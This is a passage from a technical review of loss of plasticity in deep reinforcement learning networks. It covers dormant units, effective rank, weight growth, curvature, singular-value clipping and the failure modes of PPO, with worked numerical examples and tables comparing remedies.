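A leaky ReLU unit can still become linearised, which might explain poor learning with leaky ReLU. Sine units rule out both dormancy and linearisation, because their output keeps rising and falling as z grows. Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for handwritten digits and drew new labels every 100 passes through the data. The sine units remained positive on some inputs and negative on others, but the networks got worse at learning new labels.

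Networks with no activation function did not decline. They can represent only linear functions, and ReLU networks learned the first few tasks much better. But the ReLU networks then declined until they did worse than the linear ones, whatever their depth.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a network keeps its plasticity if it stays close to linear in the right way. A sine-cosine pair does this because, for any input z, either the sine or the cosine stays within about 0.05 of a straight line between z − π/4 and z + π/4. Networks built from these pairs kept learning new random labels over 100 tasks, but they tended to overfit without regularisation. Lewandowski and colleagues tested them only on image classification.

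Linearity might also explain why leaky ReLU works so well with a steep negative slope. With a slope of 0.75 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, the function is almost a straight line, which may help as much as preventing units from dying. CReLU prevents dead units but not linearised ones, and it did worse than ReLU when Lewandowski and colleagues trained classifiers on labels that began half corrupted and gradually became clean.

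Dead units are not necessary for a network to lose plasticity, since sine networks lost it without them and DQN deteriorated with leaky ReLU. The strongest evidence that dead units contribute comes from the agent that cycled through Atari games. Nearly all the activity in two of its layers disappeared, and CReLU restored both the activity and the ability to learn. The evidence is weaker for an agent that stops improving on a single game, because CReLU brought Rainbow no clear gain in that setting. But that test used Rainbow's usual low replay ratio, and dormant units may matter more at high ratios, where they are most common.

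## Rival explanations and comparisons between remedies

Networks can lose plasticity without any dead units, so there must be other causes. Researchers have proposed features that vary in too few directions, weights that grow until each update has little effect, and a loss function that has become too sharply curved to reduce quickly. These problems and dormancy often worsen together, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary training run which one caused the loss of plasticity.

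### Falling effective rank

If the features in a value network's last hidden layer vary in only a few directions, the network may represent quite different states almost identically, which makes it hard to give them different values.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Singular values measure the size of the features along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach a set share of the total, usually 99 per cent. Gulcehre and colleagues later compared this measure with dead units. Klein and colleagues report that Kumar's team found that TD errors rose as the effective rank fell. Kumar's team traced the fall to the largest singular values outgrowing the rest, and considered bootstrapping the likely reason.

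Suppose the singular values are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first three make up 95 per cent of the total, so the effective rank is 4. If the largest then grows to 200, it makes up 99.01 per cent of the total and the effective rank drops to 1, although the other three values are unchanged. The rank can therefore collapse without any unit dying. Large average returns could have this effect, because networks tend to represent a constant in their targets along a single direction.

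The name also covers more than one measure. In Plasticine, Yuan and colleagues call the measure above "stable rank" and define effective rank as

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value's share of the total. For the original four values, this gives about 2.0 instead of 4.

The evidence that low rank causes poor learning is mixed. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the correlation between rank and performance disappeared when they compared a wide range of models and settings. Methods that raise the rank have had varied results. Kumar and colleagues penalised the largest singular values, but Klein and colleagues describe this method as very sensitive to tuning and prone to collapsing the features. InFeR, which trains the network to predict fixed random targets alongside its main task, has shown more promise. BEER adjusts the rank to the difficulty of the task, and may do better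 than methods that simply maximise rank. Klein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether low rank causes the loss of plasticity or is only a symptom.

### Growing weights and smaller effective steps

Weights tend to grow during training, and the consequences depend on whether the network uses normalisation. Layer normalisation takes the weighted sums z in a layer and computes

(zᵢ − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

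for each unit i, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. Doubling every weight and bias feeding the layer doubles z, its mean and its standard deviation alike, so the result stays the same. Such a layer is called scale-invariant.

A simple scale-invariant function of two weights is f(w) = w₁/‖w‖. It equals 0.6 both at (3, 4) and at the doubled weights (6, 8), but its gradient has length 0.16 at the first point and only 0.08 at the second. Suppose training is trying to raise f, with a learning rate of 1. The table compares a plain gradient step with a step whose length is always 0.16, which is closer to how Adam behaves:

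| Weights | f before | f after a plain gradient step | f after a step of length 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6253 | 0.6253 |
| (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6064 | 0.6127 |

Doubling the weights cuts the change in f to about a quarter for the plain step and about half for the fixed-length step, as expected from the formulas for the effective learning rate.

Training also lengthens the weight vector w. Changing the length of w does not affect f, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and a step perpendicular to a vector lengthens it. In the example, the first step increases the length from 5 to 5.003. Unless something shrinks the weights, the effective learning rate keeps falling.

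In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether this decline harms a network. They trained a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then drew new labels and kept training it, 500 times in all. Without normalisation, the weights and gradients both grew, and training became unstable. With layer normalisation, the weights grew while the gradients shrank. Both networks got worse at later tasks. But when Lyle and colleagues rescaled the normalised network's weights to their original length after every task, it kept learning as well as a fresh network.

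This is unusually direct evidence of a cause. The rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, so it could not have helped by erasing old knowledge or immediately reviving units. It made later updates more effective, which might have helped some units recover.

In agents, a falling effective learning rate can also be useful. Lyle and colleagues found that agents trained by value learning depend on it, because they can learn some parts of the value function only when their updates are small enough. Weight decay keeps the weights small and the effective rate high, which would explain why it so often hurts such agents. In experiments by Nikishin and colleagues, for example, L2 regularisation lowered SAC's score.

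Lyle and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the effective learning rate explicitly. Their method, Normalize-and-Project, applies layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues later used the same rescaling in their work on grokking. On a sequence of Atari games, an agent trained this way for 400 million frames outperformed an ordinary Rainbow agent that started with fresh weights. Some of that lead may come from the layer normalisation, which the ordinary agent lacked.

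### Sharp and degenerate curvature

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply.

High sharpness, meaning a large maximum curvature of the loss, slows learning because it limits the step size. If the loss in one direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step and diverges if ηλ is above 2. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the error in the flatter direction shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so removing 90 per cent of it takes about 230 steps. If the sharpness rises to 1,000, gradient descent diverges at that learning rate. Lowering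 the rate to 0.001 prevents this, but removing 90 per cent of the error in the flatter direction then takes about 2,300 steps.

This matches Lyle and colleagues' 2023 study, in which trained networks learned the probe task more slowly but did not get stuck at a high loss. They also tested whether training itself makes the curvature worse or any movement away from the initial weights would. Starting from the same random weights, they trained one network on a changing task and moved another in random directions, with steps of equal length. Sharpness increased in both, but the largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients also began to conflict, so an update that reduced the error on one input increased it on another. The random steps did not have this effect, so the damage depends on where training moves the weights as well as how far.

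Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, attribute the problem to a different change in curvature. According to Klein and colleagues, they argue that the Hessian's effective rank collapses, leaving the loss function curved in too few directions.

If sharpness were the main cause of plateaus, reducing it should help at least as much as a reset. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PLASTIC* by training an Atari 100k agent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each update, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where the loss is low all around. According to Klein and colleagues, SAM was very effective at reducing sharpness. But when each method was used alone,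 agents with resets earned more reward than agents with SAM, despite having significantly higher curvature.

Sharpness therefore can't be the only cause, and an agent can learn well despite it. However, the comparison only measured scores, and a reset also changes how the agent explores. Lee and colleagues suggest that flat regions help a network cope with changes in its inputs but not in its targets, so their agent combines SAM and layer normalisation with CReLU and resets.

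### Uneven singular values

A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) argue that networks lose plasticity because these factors become increasingly unequal. They measure the inequality with the condition number, the largest factor divided by the smallest.

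The same factors scale the error signal that travels back to earlier layers. If a layer has singular values of 10 and 0.01, error signals of size 1 in the two corresponding directions reach the layer below with sizes of 10 and 0.01. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because the errors tend to lie in the directions that training has already strengthened. But if a new task depends on the weak direction, the earlier layers receive almost no signal about it.

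Kastner and colleagues tested this directly by building fresh networks with a chosen number of singular values set to 1 and the rest close to zero, keeping the overall size of the weights constant. They trained the networks on handwritten digits. The fewer large singular values a network had, the more steps it needed to fit the data. These networks had no earlier training, so old data and outdated optimiser averages could not have slowed them. The inequality between singular values was extreme, though, and it is less clear how much harm the milder inequality in ordinary training does.

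They also prove that, in a two-layer linear network, the time to learn a new task can grow with the logarithm of the condition number. Linear units cannot die, so this slowdown can happen without dormancy. The guaranteed slowdown is modest, since raising the condition number from 1,000 to 1 million only doubles its logarithm.

Their remedy, SingularClip, periodically clips every singular value to the range from 1/c to c. With c = 4, the setting used for agents, the values 10 and 0.01 become 4 and 0.25, and no condition number can exceed 16 just after clipping. Kastner and colleagues compared clipping with full resets in SAC with layer normalisation, intervening every 200,000 steps. At 1 update per step, the agent with neither intervention scored best. At 4 and 8 updates, agents with either intervention handled the extra training better than the agent without one. Clipping outscored resets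 at every ratio of updates to steps. When clipping replaced the resets in BRO, the agent did better for about the first 800,000 steps, and then the two versions performed similarly.

SingularClip may beat resets because it erases less. On humanoid-stand, agents need about 400,000 steps to find any reward. At 1 update per step, the agent with resets never found any, while the one with clipping outperformed plain SAC. In classifiers, limiting only the large singular values improved results substantially, raising only the small ones had almost no benefit, and doing both worked best. Growing weights therefore probably cause much of the problem that SingularClip solves.

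### Old solutions as traps

*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) proposes that the best weights for an old task become poor local optima for a new one, where some of them get stuck. The rest of the network has to adapt around them and may learn to suppress the trapped units. On this view, dormancy is a consequence of weights getting stuck.

For his main test, he took the value network of a PPO agent that had trained for 20 million steps on HalfCheetah and had many dormant units. He retrained it to predict the output of an unrelated formula from 17 random numbers, the same number of inputs as in the original task. It learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. He concludes that a network loses the ability to learn tasks similar to those it was trained on, but not very different ones. This resembles Igl and colleagues' proposal about legacy features,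 which do most harm when they are nearly good enough for the new data.

The experiment is weak evidence that dormant units are harmless, because it changed the inputs along with the task. A unit that is silent on every HalfCheetah state may respond to random numbers, so the network may have had few dormant units on the new data. But an agent that has stopped improving at a game usually has to keep learning from similar states. The networks that Lyle and colleagues probed learned slowly but steadily, which also doesn't look like being caught in a local optimum. He tested only one agent in one environment, and the main text does not include the experiments on perturbing trapped weights that he announces in the introduction.

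### Testing several causes on the same networks

A property that explains the loss of plasticity in general should be related to it in the same way across settings. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues applied this test to 128 DQN agents with a range of tasks, optimisers and random seeds. The agents learned in the image-naming environment described earlier or in one of two variants, one with random image labels and one in which only one class brought a reward. During training, the researchers recorded several properties of each network and its score on the probe task.

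For each of four properties, they found one setting where it rose with plasticity and another where it fell:

| Property | What reversed the correlation |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | The type of image |
| Rank of the weight matrices | The type of image |
| Rank of the features | The reward |
| Share of inactive units | The reward |

On CIFAR-10 images, for example, networks with larger weights had lost more plasticity, but on handwritten digits they had lost slightly less. The correlations were weak, and in many settings there were none. Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of the four properties is a reliable causal explanation.

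The reversals rule out a simple relationship such as "more inactive units, less plasticity", but inactive units could still be harmful. A property can do some harm in every setting and still appear beneficial if something else, such as the optimiser, affects both it and plasticity. Several causes could also operate at once, with a different one dominating in each environment.

*Load Balancing Neurons* makes a similar comparison for classifiers, using two series of tasks. In one, a network learned to tell pairs of ImageNet classes apart, one pair after another. In the other, it had to recognise a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes. The researchers tracked four indicators over five runs of each method. They found no indicator that behaved consistently in both series:

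| Indicator | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR-100 set |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant units (τ = 0.01) | Most common with ordinary training | 62% with ReDo, 50% with ordinary training, 20% with shrink and perturb, 5% or less with the rest |
| Size of the weights | Depended mainly on whether the network used batch normalisation | Smallest where dormancy was highest |
| Largest singular value in any layer | No clear relation to dormancy | Highest where dormancy was highest |
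| Effective rank | 92 with ordinary training, 257 to 333 with batch normalisation and L2 regularisation | No stable order |

Across eight methods on CIFAR-100, those with more dormant units tended to have smaller weights (rank correlation −0.95), the opposite of what the usual account of growing weights predicts. The researchers explain that a dormant unit gets no gradient to make its weights grow, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. Small weights can therefore be a sign that much of a network has stopped learning. On the ImageNet pairs, ReDo had the second-highest dormancy and the largest singular value, but the methods with the next-largest singular values had almost no dormant units.

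ReDo's results on CIFAR-100 are also a reason for caution about remedies designed for one indicator. Although ReDo recycles dormant units, it ended with more of them than ordinary training did, and with lower accuracy.

The researchers prefer to track each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. A rate near zero indicates a dead unit, and a rate near 100 per cent indicates a linearised one. They also control the rate by adding an offset to z before each ReLU. After each batch, the offset rises by 0.001 if the unit has been firing too rarely and falls by the same amount if it has been firing too often. With a target rate of 50 per cent, this improved accuracy in both series, by about one percentage point on the ImageNet pairs.

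They then added the offsets to Rainbow with layer normalisation and tested this version on six Atari games, with five runs each. It scored best in four games and tied for best in the other two. On DemonAttack, most units still fired rarely with layer normalisation alone, and the offsets raised both their activity and the agent's score. On BattleZone, where normalisation had already made more units active, the offsets had little effect.

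These results support the idea that inactivity limits learning in some agents, because the method changes when units fire without resetting their weights. But good learning doesn't require evenly balanced activity. The most accurate network on the ImageNet pairs had layer normalisation without the learned scale and shift, and its units' firing rates were spread from 0 to 100 per cent. Forcing all the rates towards 50 per cent lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

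### Why layer normalisation works

Many of the most successful remedies include layer normalisation. One of several proposed explanations for its success is that it keeps the pre-activations z centred near zero, which makes units less likely to die or become linearised.

Another is that normalisation before the ReLU lets a dead unit receive some gradient through its neighbours, as noted earlier. Take a layer of two ReLU units with z = (−3, 4), and use a simpler form of normalisation that divides both values by the length of the vector, which is 5. The normalised values are −0.6 and 0.8, so the units output 0 and 0.8. If the first unit's z rises from −3 to −2, the length falls to about 4.47 and the second unit's output rises to 0.89. The exact rate of change at the starting point is:

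∂(output of unit 2)/∂z₁ = −z₁z₂ / ‖z‖³ = 12/125 = 0.096

Without normalisation this derivative would be zero. Training pushes the first unit back towards positive values if a higher output from the second unit would reduce the loss, and further down if a lower output would, so recovery is possible but not certain. Lyle and colleagues note that such gradients are usually much smaller than those of an active unit, but an optimiser like Adam can still turn them into steps of useful size.

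Studies of transformers support the view that these extra gradients matter. Klein and colleagues cite work that found that the benefit comes mainly from the gradients passing through the mean and standard deviation, rather than from the centred values.

Layer normalisation limits very large gradients and reduces overestimated values, so it can prevent value divergence as well as dormancy. It also lowers the effective learning rate as the weights grow, and value learning may need this reduction. If an agent improves with layer normalisation, the improvement therefore can't show which of these problems had been limiting the agent's performance.

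In 2023, Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization after every hidden layer of Double DQN and changed nothing else. Scores improved across the 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In the games that benefited most, the gradients for different inputs also became less strongly correlated. This fits their explanation, which links plasticity loss to the curvature of the loss landscape, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that better plasticity caused the higher scores.

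### Which remedies do best

The same study compared remedies on the probe task, which measures plasticity more directly than a game score. Lyle and colleagues trained four kinds of network on their image environments for 100 rounds of 1,000 steps. They tested layer normalisation, weight decay, spectral normalisation, shrink and perturb, resets of the last layer, and a "two-hot" output, which predicts probabilities over a grid of values instead of a single number.

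Layer normalisation and the two-hot output preserved the most plasticity, in some cases more than resetting the last layer. Methods that perturbed or penalised the weights tended to help less. The two-hot output, however, made the learned policy less stable in several cases and needed very different optimiser settings. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even a convolutional network large enough to fill a graphics processor's memory lost some.

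In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman and colleagues compared combinations of remedies in SAC. Klein and colleagues report that resets worked particularly well combined with L2 regularisation or layer normalisation. L2 did poorly on its own in SAC, so a remedy's value can depend on the other remedies used with it. It can also depend on the tasks, because methods that succeed in the DeepMind Control Suite do not always succeed with the simulated robot arm of Meta-World.

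Spectral normalisation, a general technique that divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, also outperformed some more specialised methods. It reduced overestimation more than using the lower of two critics' estimates did, and it reduced dormancy more than some methods that target individual units, such as ReDo.

After reviewing about 50 remedies, Klein and colleagues conclude that general regularisation techniques from supervised learning often outperform methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. They also examine six published methods that combine remedies. Four include layer normalisation, three include full resets and two include L2 regularisation. These counts reflect what researchers choose to use and don't establish which remedies work best.

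Klein and colleagues' survey includes exceptions to this conclusion. They say that resets aimed at particular units or layers do much better than untargeted ones where plasticity loss is severe, and that L2 regularisation often interferes with value learning. Their conclusion seems to fit normalisation better than penalties on large weights. Even when a general technique scores higher, the result is weak evidence about why agents stop improving, because such techniques can raise the score of a network that has lost no plasticity. Comparisons are also difficult because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, the field lacks shared benchmarks and evaluation methods.

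Klein and colleagues consider it well established that resets, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and categorical outputs improve performance. They say researchers still don't know whether resets work by removing dormant units, shrinking the weights, making optimisation easier or some combination.

The rival explanations may also describe successive stages of one process. Klein and colleagues propose that in value learning, large and changing targets produce large, unstable gradients, which make the weights grow, and that larger weights make the loss sharper. If they are right, SAM corrects only a late stage, which could be why it helped less than resets in the Atari agent.

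## Agents that learn without a replay buffer

Researchers can use on-policy agents such as PPO to test whether replaying old data causes the plateau. PPO trains on each batch for a few epochs and then discards it, so a transition from the first minute of training gets as many updates as one from the last. If PPO also stops improving, heavy sampling of early transitions can't be the reason. Its inputs and targets still change as the policy improves, and it trains on each batch several times, so those remain possible causes.

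PPO agents also stop improving, and some collapse entirely. As this happens, their units often become inactive, much as in DQN. But several remedies that help agents with a replay buffer don't help PPO agents. On one widely used robot benchmark, a loss of exploration seems to explain much of the decline.

### The simulated ant

Dohare and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged ant to walk by controlling its eight joints. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so the ant had to adapt its gait. Over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Making Adam's two running averages adapt at the same speed helped, but the agent's performance still declined over later changes. Adding L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation, largely prevented the decline.

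Dohare and colleagues also kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, which is closer to the conditions of an ordinary plateau. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By then most of the network's units were dormant, the rank of its features had dropped and its weights had grown steadily. L2 regularisation stopped the growth and reduced the damage, but it kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. When they added continual backpropagation, the agent had few dormant units and kept improving throughout. They always combined continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularisation because it was too sensitive to its settings without it, so the results don't show what replacing units achieves alone.

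The agent's collapse under constant friction is evidence that the narrow form of the primacy bias is not a general explanation. The agent never trained more on early data than on later data, and it improved for millions of steps before it declined.

Dormant units also accumulate in other PPO agents. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these units rarely recovered in an agent that adjusted video quality as the internet connection changed. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a PPO agent learning to hover a drone in wind crashed after 10 million steps, while versions with L2 regularisation kept working.

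However, a high count of dormant units can overstate how many have stopped learning. *PRIME* counted a unit as dormant if its activation was below half the layer's mean, a much higher threshold than usual. In one layer of the policy network, about 45 per cent of the units were dormant but only about 17 per cent had very small gradients, so at least half of the dormant units still received a sizeable learning signal. Resetting only units that were dormant and also had very small gradients raised the interquartile mean return by 25 per cent.

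### How inactive units weaken PPO's limit on policy change

PPO should be hard to damage suddenly, because it limits how far each round of training can move the policy. For every recorded action, it computes the ratio

r = new probability of the action / its probability when the agent took it

and maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent took a better-than-average action that had probability 0.5. Once training raises that probability to 0.6, the example no longer produces a gradient.

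Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, investigated why this limit doesn't prevent collapse. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, using standard networks without normalisation. The pre-activations in the policy's last hidden layer grew in every game and task, and the rank of its features fell in five of the six games. Training for more epochs on each batch made both problems appear sooner, just as a higher replay ratio does in off-policy agents. Performance collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the MuJoCo tasks.

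In one collapsed policy, all the units in the last hidden layer were dead. Only the output layer's constant biases still affected its choices, so it gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. The critic's features still had a high rank, so the critic had not caused the collapse. This is unusually clear evidence that dead units can make an agent fail, but it comes from the final stage of the damage and doesn't show what started it.

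The limit fails because it applies to each example separately. It works well only if an update for one state has little effect on the policy in other states, and this stops being true when few units are active. Moalla and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a policy that has a single active unit and two possible actions. Suppose that unit outputs 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and that the same action is good in both. If w is the difference between the unit's outgoing weights to the two actions, the probability of the good action is 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>) in x and 1/(1 + e<sup>−2w</sup>) in y. Training raises w:

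| w | Probability in x | Probability in y | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither state has reached it |
| 0.203 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Examples from y stop producing a gradient |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Examples from x stop too |

After the ratio in state y reaches the limit of 1.2, updates for state x keep raising the action's probability in y, and the ratio there ends at 1.38. With tanh units, the outputs in the two states can have opposite signs, in which case making the action more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other.

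The agents' training records fit this account. The ratios went furthest beyond the limit when the features had very low rank, but showed no clear relation to rank while the features were still rich. The failure of the limit therefore better explains the rapid decline of an already damaged policy than the slow deterioration before it.

Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes to the features themselves:

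penalty = average over the batch of ‖z_new(s) − z_old(s)‖²

Here z_old and z_new are the pre-activations before and during the current round of training. The penalty applies to pre-activations instead of outputs because a dead unit passes no gradient back from its output. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty reduced the number of dead units, raised the rank and prevented the collapse. It also slows every change in the hidden layers, so some of the benefit may come from smaller steps. Resetting Adam's averages for each batch, or making both averages adapt at the same speed, improved the features but did not prevent the collapse.

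### Which remedies work for PPO

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared remedies more systematically. Their main task was a small maze in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training lasted ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes, and the environment changed between rounds in one of three ways:

- **Permute:** the positions of the input pixels were shuffled.
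- **Window:** 100 new mazes replaced the old ones.
- **Expand:** 100 new mazes were added to the old ones.

The experiments compared agents that kept their weights between rounds with agents that started each round with a fresh network. Agents that kept their weights fell behind when the pixels were shuffled or the mazes were replaced. When mazes were added, these agents benefited from earlier training on the mazes they had seen but did worse on new ones. With five runs per method, however, the difference from a fresh network was statistically significant only for shuffled pixels.

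The table gives t-values for that condition. A positive value means the agent did worse than one that started each round with a fresh network, and values above about 2.3 are statistically significant.

| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Concatenated ReLU | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Plasticity injection | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Reset of the last layer | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| L2 regularisation | −0.1 | 3.0 |
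| Layer normalisation | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Shrink and perturb | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Regenerative regularisation | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Soft shrink and perturb with layer normalisation | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Regenerative regularisation penalises the distance between the weights and their initial values. Soft shrink and perturb mixes in fresh weights after every update, at one part in a million in these experiments. If its gradient were zero, a weight would still keep 37 per cent of its value after a million updates. Both methods continually pull the network back towards its initial state. Both were among the best on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, each raised the reward of an agent given a bonus for exploring.

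Concatenated ReLU worked when the mazes changed but failed badly when the pixels were shuffled, even though its units can't die. So preventing dead units is not enough when the network has to relearn its features from the input up. Juliani and Ash used the version with half as many weights, but Abbas and colleagues found that this version preserved plasticity in Rainbow, so the smaller size doesn't obviously explain the failure.

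Plasticity injection failed, but this result is less informative because Juliani and Ash applied it only to the final layer, which is linear. ReDo reduced the loss of plasticity when the pixels were shuffled, but it did worse than no remedy when mazes were added. Layer normalisation preserved the ability to fit the training mazes but not to generalise to new ones.

They also looked for measurements that predicted these results. Networks with larger weights and more dead units tended to do worse. When they put five measurements into one regression, the size of the weights and of the gradients predicted performance on the training mazes, and the number of dead units added nothing. On new mazes, the number of dead units was the strongest predictor and the size of the weights was not significant. Each regression used only 27 results and several related measurements, so this difference is only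 suggestive, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that fitting and generalisation can decline separately.

### Copying the policy into a fresh network

PPO has no stored data from which to relearn after a reset. The method that Igl and colleagues proposed, ITER (iterated relearning), therefore trains the new network to imitate the old one first:

1. PPO trains the current network, called the teacher, as usual.
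2. A freshly initialised student then starts learning from the same batches while the teacher continues to act and train.
3. Once the student performs as well as the teacher, it takes over, and the process repeats.

The student's loss is

α · KL(teacher's policy ‖ student's policy) + β · (teacher's value − student's value)² + PPO's own losses

The weights α and β fall to zero during imitation, so the student gradually moves from copying the teacher to learning from rewards. Because both networks train on each batch as it arrives, ITER needs no buffer. A version that stored recent data for the student performed about as well.

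ITER improved PPO on a task set in one to four connected rooms, and it helped most in layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues also tested it on games from ProcGen, a benchmark that separates training levels from new ones. On average, ITER improved scores on the new levels, even though all the agents already used weight decay. In Climber, it did so without improving performance on the training levels. The old network had evidently learned good behaviour for the training levels, but with features that generalised poorly.

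Earlier training can therefore hold back PPO agents even though they don't replay early data. This supports the broad idea behind the primacy bias, that old features persist, but not the claim that replaying early transitions is necessary. Some of the gain may come from something else, because training a fresh network to imitate a classifier of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never change.

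### Loss of exploration

For continuous actions, PPO usually computes an average action μ for each state and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The agent also learns σ, which often shrinks during training. Grieco and colleagues argue that this shrinkage causes much of what researchers have described as loss of plasticity in PPO.

For a single action a, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is

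(a − μ) / σ²

The difference a − μ is typically about as large as σ, so the gradient is about 1/σ. Differentiating again gives a curvature of about 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times as large, so a learning rate that used to be safe can become unstable. Grieco and colleagues confirmed both relations by repeatedly resetting σ during training and measuring the gradients and sharpness as σ shrank again.

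They then repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 runs per method. In ordinary PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, while L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation kept σ higher. To test whether the higher σ explained the success of these two methods, they trained ordinary PPO but made σ follow the path it had taken in the agent with L2 regularisation. The two agents then performed about equally well. When they switched off the noise to evaluate the final policies, continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent lower than either of those agents.

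Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why these remedies work. The experiment is good evidence that σ matters on this benchmark, but dormant units may still contribute, because a small σ causes large gradients that could make units dormant. A shrinking σ also can't explain every collapse. Atari agents choose among discrete actions and have no σ, and the collapsed policy that Moalla and colleagues examined chose its actions almost at random.

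In another test, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm using 4,096 copies of the environment in parallel, then locked its base joint and continued training. Agents whose σ was reset to its initial value adapted within 100 rounds of training, and did much better than those that only received a bonus for random behaviour. The advantage carried over to a real arm, although that test used only one trained policy per method. Resetting σ left the network's weights unchanged, so the network must still have been able to learn the new task once the agent explored more. But the original training had included regular resets of σ, which may have preserved the network's ability to learn.

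### More environments in parallel

Modern simulators can run thousands of copies of an environment at once, giving PPO larger and more varied batches. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of collecting data in parallel in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, training on ten Atari games for 100 million steps with five runs each. PPO did better with 128 environments running for 8 steps each than with 8 environments running for 128 steps, although both produce 1,024 transitions per batch. The 128 environments covered a wider range of states.

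Increasing the number of environments without shortening the runs gave larger batches, and agents then had fewer dormant units, smaller weights and higher-rank features. Doubling the epochs from four to eight hurt performance, but doubling the number of environments made up for it. Since the total number of steps stayed the same, larger batches may also have meant fewer updates, which could itself reduce dormancy. The benefits were much smaller in PQN, which also learns without a replay buffer but trains a value function instead of a policy.

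*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) attributes plateaus to overly large policy updates rather than damage to the network. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how to improve the policy. If PPO changes the policy too much in response, the policy moves back and forth around a local optimum without settling. If this is right, changing the policy less in each round, or collecting more data for each round, should end the plateau. The paper reports substantial gains from more parallel environments in Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks.

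This could explain many plateaus in agents whose networks are healthy, as well as some of the gains that Mayor and colleagues saw. It is a less convincing explanation for the ant. When Grieco and colleagues let σ shrink as in ordinary PPO but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ², the collapse disappeared, but the agent still levelled off at a reward slightly above 2,000, about half of what agents with the other remedies achieved.
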